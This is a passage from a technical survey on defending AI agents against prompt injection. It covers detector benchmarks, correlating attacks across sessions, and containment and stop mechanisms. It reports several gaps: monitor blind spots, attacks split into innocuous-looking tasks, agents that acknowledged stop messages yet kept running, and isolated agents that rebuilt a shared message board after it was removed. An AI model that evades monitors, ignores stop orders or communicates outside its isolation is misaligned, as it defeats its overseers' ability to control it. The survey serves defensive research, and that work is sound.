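The best single text detector used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether text contained a malicious instruction. It flagged 0.1% of the harmless pieces and an average of 28% of the malicious ones. It caught 96% of the web text from one attack, but none of the text meant to influence the agent without an explicit instruction. Two other detectors had almost no false alarms but caught nothing. Some attacks were easier to detect from screenshots. Text detectors missed nearly all the malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots that showed them.

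BrowseSafe++ tests newer models, mostly on injections from live websites. The two pages in each of its 38,675 pairs are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of page. When the models read the pages as HTML, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 97% of the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4.0% but caught about 80%. With one page per session, the company in the example would get about 14,300 false alarms a month from GPT-6 Astra and 4,000 from Claude Opus 5.5.

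Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller detector, which caught about 98% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.35% on HTML, at a fraction of the cost. It had an advantage because it was trained on other pairs from the same collection. When the pages were given to it as Markdown, a simpler text format, its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4%.

All these detection rates may also be too high because the live injections in the benchmark all come from pages that the browser agent's classifier or the text patterns had flagged. Attacks that escaped both are missing, and they are probably harder to detect than the ones included.

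Results also depend on how refusals are scored. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages. On HTML, its false-alarm rate was 6.5% when refusals were excluded and 23.6% when each refusal counted as a flag.

A model that can recognise an injection does not necessarily resist it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and recorded which injections they followed. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when its only job was to look for attacks. A good detection score therefore cannot replace a prevention test, even when the detector and the agent are the same model.

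### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Many harmless documents contain instructions, including invoices, manuals, bug reports and help pages. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved material. Most of the errors involved text with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on harmless prompts that could be mistaken for attacks. Their best detector, a small language model they had trained for the purpose, did well in ordinary testing. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision and reaches 1 only if both are perfect, was 0.988, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that touched on subjects such as security or the instructions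 given to AI models, and 48% of another 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. Among thresholds that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-alarm rate on the public prompts averaged 23% over five training runs. In the run that Shire and Kim examined most closely, the detector was confidently wrong about 32% of all the harmless lookalikes, scoring them 0.9 or more out of 1. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts but left most of those on the public ones. A developer who writes both the training examples and the test could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem has gone away.

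These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so the invoice firm should not expect false alarms in 31% of its sessions. A company whose agent reads security reports all day might come closer to that rate.

### Content unlike the training data

Detectors often do worse on material from a new source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models reading those texts. When Fomin used the standard test, training on part of each dataset and testing on the rest, the classifiers scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead kept a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, the figure fell to 91.2%.

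One reason is that several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can then score well by recognising a text's source, for example by learning that anything formatted like a certain company's emails is safe. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) examined what this means for agents. Liu ran AgentDojo's correct sequence of tool calls for each task without a language model, first with no attacks present, so every tool result was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, reran the calls and labelled every result that changed as injected. A second simulation, τ-bench, supplied customer-service tasks. Liu compared 15 detectors on both and on BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code. The table shows five of them. Its first two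 columns use each detector's normal threshold, and the rest use the threshold that produces 1% false alarms on the given benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught: BIPIA | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
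| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which at its normal threshold would stop most of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. One tool result it flagged was a short message confirming a password change. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 emails, tables and code samples from BIPIA, which explains its score on that benchmark. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. This training did not help it detect the instructions in tool results, where it caught 52% of the results containing those 53 and 56% of those containing the nine it had not trained on. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap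 between them and the training data examined. It had trained on documents and tool results with other instructions planted in them.

False-alarm rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did. Liu therefore recommends measuring false alarms on the tool results of the agent that the detector will protect, which is easy because it requires no attacks. The detection rates are best treated as upper limits because Liu used fixed attacks and set each threshold on the same harmless results used for scoring.

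The mismatch can be even greater when a detector trained on text is used to judge actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes using a classifier trained on the text of injections to screen an agent's actions. The system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, and the classifier was responsible for 14 of them, including ordinary file changes and emails.

### Actions that no detector sees

Trace completeness is the extent to which a trace records everything the agent read, did and got back. Qi and colleagues say evaluations should measure it, and they recommend tamper-evident logging at every stage of an agent's work. Detection from traces depends on it, because an unrecorded action cannot raise an alert. If the invoice firm logs payments but not changes to the supplier notes, any detector that relies on the log will miss a false account number being added to the agent's memory.

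Gaps in the trace can also make the measured detection rate too high. Suppose the firm suffers 100 attacks, the trace records 90, and the detector flags 81 of those. The detection rate calculated from the trace is 90%, but the true rate is 81%. The firm can find some of the gaps by comparing the trace with a record the agent does not produce, such as the bank's ledger.

An action can also be recorded without ever reaching the detector. To save time, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without sending these actions to its classifier, on the grounds that users can review the edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had, partly because of those unchecked edits. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*,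 142 of the test's 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and the system let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. Among the actions that the classifier did examine, the miss rate was 70%. These figures imply that 51 of the 142 never reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third of them.

The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure comes from real sessions and measures how well the classifier judges the actions it receives, while the 81% comes from tasks designed to be ambiguous and measures how much of what the agent does gets past the whole system.

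### Why monitors need tests of their own

A month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked, or that the monitor has stopped working. It may have lost its connection to the logs, or an update may have changed the format of the data it reads. A small change in settings can also greatly affect a detector's results. The Sheltron detector accepts a label for the type of text it is reading. When Zhuowen Liu labelled harmless tool results from τ-bench as "other" instead of as tool results, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.4% to 85.6%.

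In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported gaps in one large developer's monitoring of its own AI agents. Testing only the detector would miss many such gaps. The invoice firm would have to send a harmless test case through the whole chain, from the mailbox to the person who reads the alerts, and time that person's response.

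## Recognising one attack across many sessions

A working monitor still delivers its alerts one at a time, and an attack may consist of several events that each look trivial, such as the false invoices at the invoice firm and its sister company and the failed payments in another office. Incident correlation has to link enough alerts to reveal the attack without including so many unrelated ones that they hide it.

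### How harmless events add up

Whether an action is harmful can depend on what happened in other sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a settings file in one session, summarises it in another and sends a report to an outside address in a third. Each step is ordinary work, but if the file contained passwords and the report contains the summary, the agent has leaked them.

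An agent usually starts each session with a new conversation, so an attack that spans sessions has to persist somewhere else, such as in the agent's memory, a shared file or a database row. Azarafrooz points out that these stores often don't record where a value came from. Once the invoice agent has saved the false account number in its supplier notes, nothing in the notes distinguishes it from a genuine one.

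Some attackers deliberately spread their work over several sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty victims, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. These attackers were the agent's own users, whereas the false invoice comes from an outsider, but in both cases the evidence is spread across sessions that nobody would normally read together.

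### How security teams join alerts

Security teams had this problem long before AI agents. *GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the system that joins alerts in Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that collects them from a company's email, devices, user accounts and cloud services. Every few minutes, the system compares the latest alerts with those of the past 72 hours. It links two alerts if they come from the same organisation, share at least one of 17 identifiers and occur close enough in time. Alerts connected by these links form an incident.

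| Shared identifier | Longest time between two alerts |
|---|---|
| Email campaign | 72 hours |
| Cloud session | 48 hours |
| Web address | 48 hours |
| User account | 24 hours |
| Device | 24 hours |
| Cloud resource | 24 hours |
| Email sender | 12 hours |
| IP address | 8 hours |

The time limits keep unrelated alerts apart. Without them, all of a company's alerts can start to merge indiscriminately into one incident, which Freitas and Gharib call a "black hole". Noisy detection rules can cause the same problem. Nearly half of all alerts come from rules that customers wrote, and some of these rules fire thousands of times a day. The system therefore links a rule's alerts to those of other rules only if the rule passes several checks, including that it produces fewer than 20 alerts a day.

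The order of events can also link them to one attack. Microsoft's documentation for Defender gives the example of a user clicking a malicious link soon after a phishing email is detected. It also lists cases in which Defender will not automatically merge two incidents that appear to belong together, such as when one is already closed or they are assigned to different people. If a clerk at the invoice firm closes the first ticket as a supplier's mistake, the second ticket will not reopen it.

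Freitas and Gharib report that 99% of the system's correlations are correct, based on customer feedback and a review of thousands of them by Microsoft's own researchers. This is good evidence that the links it makes are sound, but it does not measure how many it misses. In *An Agentic AI Flow for Alert Correlation in Enterprise Networks*, a conference poster from Purdue University, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that Microsoft's managed detection service often splits an attack on several users into disconnected incidents.

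These rules would probably not detect the invoice campaign. Its events are a week apart, which is longer than any of the time limits, and the sister company may count as a separate organisation. A chain of alerts at short intervals could connect events over a longer period, but only if each step raised an alert, and an agent saving a note about a supplier normally does not raise one.

### What agent logs need to record

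Joining events by account works only if the log records the right account. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), logs often do not distinguish actions an agent takes on a user's behalf from actions the user takes directly. If the invoice agent works under a clerk's account, its payments and the clerk's will look the same in the log. The log therefore needs separate identifiers for the person and the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the agent's identifier should persist over time and refer to only one running copy, because a firm may run twenty copies of the same agent.

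Other proposals cover the links between events. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that ties each tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission the agent used. When one agent passes work to another, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records which agent made the request, what authority it passed on, and which event in its own log led to the request. The table combines these proposals and adds two identifiers needed for the invoice case, one for each source document and one for each memory entry.

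| Identifier | What it joins in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Person and agent, separately | All payments by one copy of the agent, apart from the clerk's own |
| Session | Opening the invoice and saving the new account number |
| Source document or sender | Invoices from one sender that agents in different offices opened |
| Memory entry | Saving the account number and using it a month later |
| Parent event | A request from one agent and the payment another agent made |
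| Tool call and permission | A payment and the approval that allowed it |

There is no settled standard for these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent, the conversation and the data source, but requires them only where applicable or available and still labels them as in development. Recording the text that the model received is also optional. A firm could therefore follow the draft exactly and have no copy of the account number in the invoice, which may be the only link between two events.

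When several agents work together, someone also has to keep their logs consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this task to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents.

### CSTM-Bench

Identifiers can bring the right sessions together, but a person or a program still has to recognise the attack in them. Azarafrooz published CSTM-Bench in April 2026 to measure how well language models do this. The benchmark has 54 scenarios, 26 with an attack and 28 without. Each is a log of an agent's sessions, and the attack scenarios average about 24 sessions. Only 109 of the roughly 1,200 messages in the benchmark belong to an attack, or about four in each attack scenario.

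A reader of such a log needs to know what the agent is allowed to do, so each scenario comes with one of seven written policies. These cover agents that work in customer support, data processing, code review, financial advice, IT operations, office assistance and cryptocurrency. The customer-support agent, for example, may answer questions about products, orders and accounts, but must not run code, reveal internal systems or share credentials. Attack scenarios lead up to a violation of the policy through steps that are meant to look like legitimate work.

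Fourteen of the benign scenarios are plain and contain only routine work. The other 14 are confusable, meaning their sessions form a pattern that resembles an attack but stays within the policy. In half of these, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more item. In the rest, parallel agents receive instructions that look coordinated only when read together.

Azarafrooz compared three readers, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

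- The session reader judges one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session appears to break the policy.
- The full-log reader receives every message in chronological order and gives one verdict on the whole log.
- The memory reader also gives one verdict, but receives at most 50 selected fragments. A separate program selects them by comparing each message with examples of text that complies with the policy and keeping those that differ enough.

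The readers then judged a second set of the same scenarios, with the attack sessions reworded so that each looked innocuous on its own. The benign scenarios did not change, so each reader has only one set of false-alarm rates.

| Reader | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, reworded set | False alarms, plain | False alarms, confusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
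| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

### What the readers missed

The session reader judges each session in isolation, and it missed 12 of the reworded attacks because no single session in them looked wrong. Azarafrooz designed the reworded set to defeat this reader, so the size of the drop is not surprising. The more informative result is that the full-log reader caught five of those 12, using the same model but with related requests side by side.

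The full-log reader, by contrast, has all the evidence but can still overlook it. In the first set, it missed three attacks that the session reader caught. The longest log took up only 14.8% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the reader received every message in full. Azarafrooz concludes that it overlooked the signs of an attack among the harmless messages. In the reworded set, the full-log reader judged the whole log to be routine in six more scenarios, although the session reader still flagged at least one session in each.

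Part of this difference may instead arise because the session reader flags scenarios more easily. It judges about 24 sessions per attack scenario, and one flagged session is enough to flag the whole scenario. The benign scenarios average about 17 sessions, so a false-alarm rate of 1.4% per session would account for the 21% false-alarm rate on plain scenarios if the errors are independent. The two readers also had different prompts. The benchmark has only one setting for the amount of harmless traffic, so it cannot show whether the full-log reader would catch more attacks with less of it.

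Together, the session and full-log readers would have caught 19 of the 26 reworded attacks, as many as the memory reader caught alone, but they would have raised false alarms on at least 64% of the confusable scenarios. All three readers together would have caught 21. Two of the five attacks that every reader missed involve several agents. In one, an agent delegates forbidden work to a sub-agent, and in the other, agents coordinate without any explicit agreement.

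### How much the study can support

CSTM-Bench is a small study by one author, Azarafrooz, who works at the security company Intrinsec AI. The memory reader's selection method overlaps with a plug-in that the company has published. The scenarios are synthetic, and all the readers used models from one family. Azarafrooz released the scenarios but not the code, and did not try to improve the first-draft prompts. These are reasons to repeat the study independently, and Azarafrooz also calls for larger tests with models from several providers.

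With so few scenarios, the percentages are imprecise. The memory reader caught 19 out of 26, which is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 86%. The full-log reader caught 13 out of 26, which is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 68%. A scenario-by-scenario comparison is more informative. The memory reader caught seven reworded attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the memory reader's advantage is plausible but unproven.

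The reason for that advantage is also uncertain. The longest attack scenario has 40 messages, so none reached the limit of 50 fragments. The advantage must have come from the filter that removed ordinary messages, the order of the remaining ones, or the prompt written for this reader. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the prompt as an open question.

The paper is inconsistent on some details. It reports that rewording made every session innocuous in 14 of the attack scenarios, which would leave 12 for the session reader to catch, but its results show that reader catching 14. It also gives three different counts (6, 16 and 19) of the attack types that include a marked moment of harm, so it is hard to tell how many attacks a reader could have stopped in time. The full-log reader gives its verdict only after the last session anyway.

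Flagging an attack scenario counts as detecting every attack message in it, even if the reader has not worked out which sessions belong together. The scores therefore measure whether a reader notices something wrong in a log that somebody has already assembled.

The benchmark's composite score needs particularly careful interpretation because 70% of it is an F1 score that combines recall with an unusual measure of precision. The paper defines precision as one minus the false-alarm rate on benign scenarios, which, unlike the usual measure, does not depend on how common attacks are. The memory reader's precision is 89% by this definition. But if one log in 10,000 contained an attack and the benign logs kept the benchmark's even split between plain and confusable, that reader would raise nearly 1,500 false alarms for each reworded attack it caught.

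The other 30% of the score measures how stable the memory's contents are, which affects computing costs. The session and full-log readers have no such memory, so they automatically get full marks. As a result, the full-log reader has a higher composite score than the memory reader on both sets, although it catches fewer attacks and raises more false alarms. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the composite cannot be used to compare them.

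The paper also rules out using a score to support claims about "absolute rates on real production traffic", about the method that selects the memory's contents, or about threats outside the benchmark's own classification of attacks. So the invoice firm cannot conclude that a memory reader would catch 73% of the attacks on its agents.

### Finding the sessions that belong together

An attacker's sessions may be scattered among millions of others under different accounts, so a company that provides agents to the public has no assembled log of the attack to start from. Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, built a monitor for this problem. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar earlier ones from any account. If the request looks doubtful, or if its group contains enough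 suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the request. Most requests never reach this last step, and about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers split each cyberattack between several accounts and hid it in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

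| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouped | 85.0% | 4.30% |

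Grouping helped at both levels of harmless traffic. With the heavier traffic, it also shortened detection delay, from 37.2 attacker turns to 25.4 on the researchers' measure of the slowest detections.

Unlike CSTM-Bench, this experiment varied the amount of harmless traffic, and more of it made the attacks harder to find. To catch about 85% of the attacks, the grouped monitor had to refuse something in roughly 3% of harmless conversations at the lower traffic level and 4.3% at the higher one. Brown and colleagues report that the grouped monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Real attacks may be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. For the company in the earlier example, with 100,000 sessions a month, a 4.3% rate would mean refusals in about 4,300 harmless sessions each month.

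Similarity can suggest that two requests are related, but it cannot prove that they come from one attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that joining requests requires a reliable way to link identities, which request content alone cannot provide. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that looked for groups of harmful requests across independent conversations but often missed harmful tasks that users had split up.

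### How little other work there is

Most other 2026 research on attacks across sessions measures whether the attacks succeed, not whether a defender would recognise them. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) presents 486 test cases in shopping, travel and finance. Each case ends the session in which the attack arrived, discards the conversation but keeps the agent's memory and files, then starts a new session with a harmless request. *MemHarmBench* (2026) also tests whether an agent stores a malicious instruction from outside material and acts on it in a later session.

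These tests still help explain why correlation matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks that pass from one session to the next through saved files. The attacks succeeded in 64.7% of 1,890 runs. In 53% of all runs, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have had no reason to report a problem.

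There is even less evidence on multi-agent systems. The proposals for agent identifiers and handoff records describe what to log, but they do not measure whether defenders with such logs recognise more attacks. CSTM-Bench includes some multi-agent scenarios, but too few to support a separate result. CSTM-Bench and the study by Brown and colleagues provide the main published measurements from 2026, and neither tested a conventional correlation system on agent logs. It is therefore unknown how often such a system would link the invoice firm's three events, even if the logs contained every identifier in the table above.

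## How containment and recovery are tested

Containment tests assume that an attack has succeeded, for example that the invoice agent has accepted the false account number and is about to use it. They measure how much the agent can reach, how quickly somebody can stop it, and what the firm will have to repair afterwards. Testers do not need a working injection for this. They can instruct a copy of the agent to do the forbidden things, or replace the model with a script that requests them, so that the result does not depend on whether the model refuses.

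What one mistake or compromise can affect is usually called its blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as the resources an agent can reach and the effects it can have before it needs a new authorisation. A warning in the prompt does not shrink it, because the agent still has the same passwords, file permissions, network connections and tools.

### Six limits

| Limit | How it works | What testers check |
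|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its current task needs | Whether it can open, change or pay anything else |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent's passwords and access keys expire when the job ends | Whether a copied key still works afterwards |
| Isolated execution | The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems | Whether anything inside can reach files, accounts or agents outside |
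| Network allowlist | The agent can connect only to listed addresses | Whether other connections fail, and what the listed services will accept |
| Human approval | Certain actions wait for a person's consent | Whether the action really waits, and whether the person notices a harmful request |
| Stop mechanism | A person or program can halt the agent | Whether running and queued actions stop too |

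Testers can easily make these checks too narrow. Few people refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, so confirming that the approval window appears is little evidence that approval works. A sandbox test has to include the services that agents share. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another turned a shared software repository into a message board in July 2026. Newly started agents rebuilt the board within two days of its removal.

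Most of these limits appear in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and agents should run in separate zones without permission to change the logs. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want organisations to extend an agent's access in stages, be able to return to a known good version, and regularly test their plans for responding to a compromised agent.

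The guidance contains recommendations but no test results, so the invoice firm cannot learn from it how much any of these measures would help. The agencies describe methods for evaluating agent security as still evolving.

### A limit on paper and a limit under test

A limit passes a test when someone tries to exceed it in the running system and fails. Writing the limit into a policy or settings file does not show that it works. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* warns that untested controls "degrade quietly" as settings and attack techniques change, so tests need to be repeated.

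Zhan and colleagues compared the controls, including stop mechanisms, in seven frameworks and protocols for building agents. CrewAI had no stop or cancel command. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, an operator can request cancellation, but according to its documentation "success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, the program that receives a cancellation may ignore it.

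*Nexus* (2026) reports a test of what happens after a request to cancel a task. The task had twelve stages, each of which wrote a record, and the testers cancelled it after the third. The task stopped there when its code checked for a cancellation before every write. Without this check, it finished all twelve stages and made eight or nine of the writes after the system had confirmed the cancellation.

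Asking the model to stop is even less reliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and sent them a stop message after the first or second command. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of these runs, the message arrived in the conversation itself, and the agents acknowledged it every time but carried on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. These are old models, and current ones may behave differently. Munirathinam also tested a program outside the model that ended the run when the stop message appeared, and it worked in all 120 trials with six models.

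*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists five guarantees for stopping an agent. Three have tests: no new tool call or model request starts, pending approval requests lapse, and helper agents stop as well. The other two are still open: the model later receives a true account of what happened, and the program shuts down properly. One of the stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

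### Sixty actions in three minutes

Four measurements describe how well containment worked:

- Resources reachable are the files, accounts and systems that the agent can read or change.
- Time to stop runs from the first harmful action until no further one can take effect.
- Actions completed before the stop are those that took effect in that time.
- Harmful state left behind is whatever can still cause damage afterwards, such as a false account number or a working password.

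Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls a minute and is stopped three minutes after its first harmful action. It can make 20 × 3 = 60 calls in that time. If it can access 100 supplier files and copies one with each call, it can copy 60 of them. To reduce that number, the firm could halve the delay, halve the number of files the agent can access, or do both.

| | Files reachable | Time to stop | Actions possible | Files copied, at most |
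|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 100 | 3 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Half the delay | 100 | 1.5 minutes | 30 | 30 |
| Half the permissions | 50 | 3 minutes | 60 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 1.5 minutes | 30 | 30 |

Halving the delay does better in this table only because the stop comes early. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute took up to an hour to contain the incident described earlier, which is enough time for 1,200 actions at this speed. The agent would by then have copied every file it could reach, so only halving the permissions would reduce the loss, from 100 files to 50. A faster stop also doesn't help if the first call leaks the one file that matters. Halving the permissions prevents that leak only if that file is among those the agent can no longer open.

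If stopping an agent takes three minutes, that might include two minutes before an alert, 50 seconds while a clerk decides what to do, and ten seconds before the stop takes effect. A faster off switch could then save ten seconds at most. Testers should therefore time the people as well as the software, and check that those people have the necessary access. *The Law of Stop* (2026) includes a scenario in which a stop fails because the person best placed to act lacks permission.

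### Stopping one agent among several

When agents share work, stopping the one that made a mistake may be too late. Zhan and colleagues tested this with seven agents at three sites. They used scripts instead of language models so that they could test every control against the same fault, such as a wrong value that one team passes to another. An alert identified the faulty output either soon after it appeared or after other agents had begun to read it. A run counted as clean if no harmful action reached a protected device or report after the alert.

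| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output and went on to act on it. Clearing the queue would not have helped much, since agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert came. Airlock, the researchers' own system, records what each agent reads and uses that record to find everything the bad data has reached. Its two settings did not differ significantly in this comparison. When affected agents also started new tasks and took undeclared actions at the highest rate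 tested, pausing everything kept 54% of the healthy work, while blocking selected actions kept 100%.

The alert in these tests was always correct and identified the source, which real alerts often fail to do. In a separate test, the alert identified only a later symptom, and 27 of 36 runs were clean. All nine failures came from the workflow in which a corrupted plan had reached every other agent. Scale was a bigger problem, as only one of 22 runs with 63 agents was clean, and records typically reached the central controller about 27 to 91 seconds late. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents do not actively try to evade the system.

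### AIR: from detection to a new rule

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, a paper from February 2026, describe a system that handles the whole response to an incident. Its owner writes rules in plain language, each with a trigger, a check and a remedy. One rule, for example, applies whenever the agent runs Python code. The check is whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then works in four stages:

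1. Detection: after each tool call, the agent inspects its surroundings and decides whether the condition in any relevant rule holds.
2. Containment: the agent uses its own tools to halt the harm, for example by switching off a television it has poured coffee on.
3. Recovery: it restores a safe state, in this case by cleaning up the coffee, and abandons the original task.
4. Eradication: it writes a new rule describing the plan that led to the incident. AIR compares later plans with this rule and blocks any that match before the agent acts.

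Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with OpenAI's GPT-5 on three kinds of agent. Code agents ran programs, embodied agents handled objects in a simulated home, and computer-use agents operated a web browser. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the risk categories in each benchmark. They counted only tasks in which the agent caused an incident, not those it refused or failed to complete. The totals below are sums of their figures for each category.

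| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Effective new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (95.6%) | 122 of 122 where possible | 535 (94.4%) |
| Embodied | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (93.7%) | 138 (96.5%) |
| Computer-use | 210 | 47 | 44 (93.6%) | 43 (91.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |

AIR's perfect remediation score for code agents covers only 7 of the 25 risk categories. Xiao and colleagues treat the harm in the other 18, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, as irreversible and do not score its remediation. Those 18 categories account for 445 of the 567 incidents, so AIR repaired only 22% of all code incidents. Some of the excluded categories do look repairable. For example, an agent that writes a faulty search pattern could presumably rewrite it.

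AIR checks after every step and the agent waits for the result, so harmful actions do not accumulate as they do in the 60-action example. Checking and repairing took about 17 seconds for code agents, 31 for embodied agents and 38 for computer-use agents. But the first harmful action, which could be deleting a file, always runs before AIR can catch it.

Incidents fell sharply when the researchers ran the same tasks again with the new rules. In 100 code tasks, they fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third, with only nine new rules. In 100 embodied tasks, they fell from 67 to 5 to 2. Because the tasks were repeated, these results are weaker evidence of how well the rules would work on new ones. Rules that GPT-5 wrote from a few examples, without human correction, detected 85% of incidents for code agents, 96% for embodied agents and 89% for computer-use agents.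 Some of the generated remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

All these figures depend on human judgments of whether an incident had occurred and whether the response was reasonable. The paper does not report how often the judges agreed. In one code category, missing default cases, it lists 30 incidents, 19 detections and 25 effective new rules, although AIR writes a rule only after detecting an incident. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low detection figure to the agent often failing to produce the bug, but runs without the bug should not have counted as incidents.

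People can disagree widely about what a good response is. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), two people independently chose between the same pairs of recovery plans, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging whether someone has cleaned up a spill is probably easier than choosing between two plans, but AIR's remediation figures would be more convincing with a second set of labels.

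AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks, so some of those runs may have given AIR little to misjudge. A more basic weakness is that the agent that caused the harm also decides whether harm occurred and repairs it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning. An injection that has taken over that reasoning could also affect the check.

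### Why deleting the planted text is not enough

After the stop, the invoice firm still has a false account number in its systems and perhaps a payment to recover. Once it has preserved the evidence, it has to repair four things:

1. Poisoned memory: remove the false number from the supplier notes and from anything the agent derived from them.
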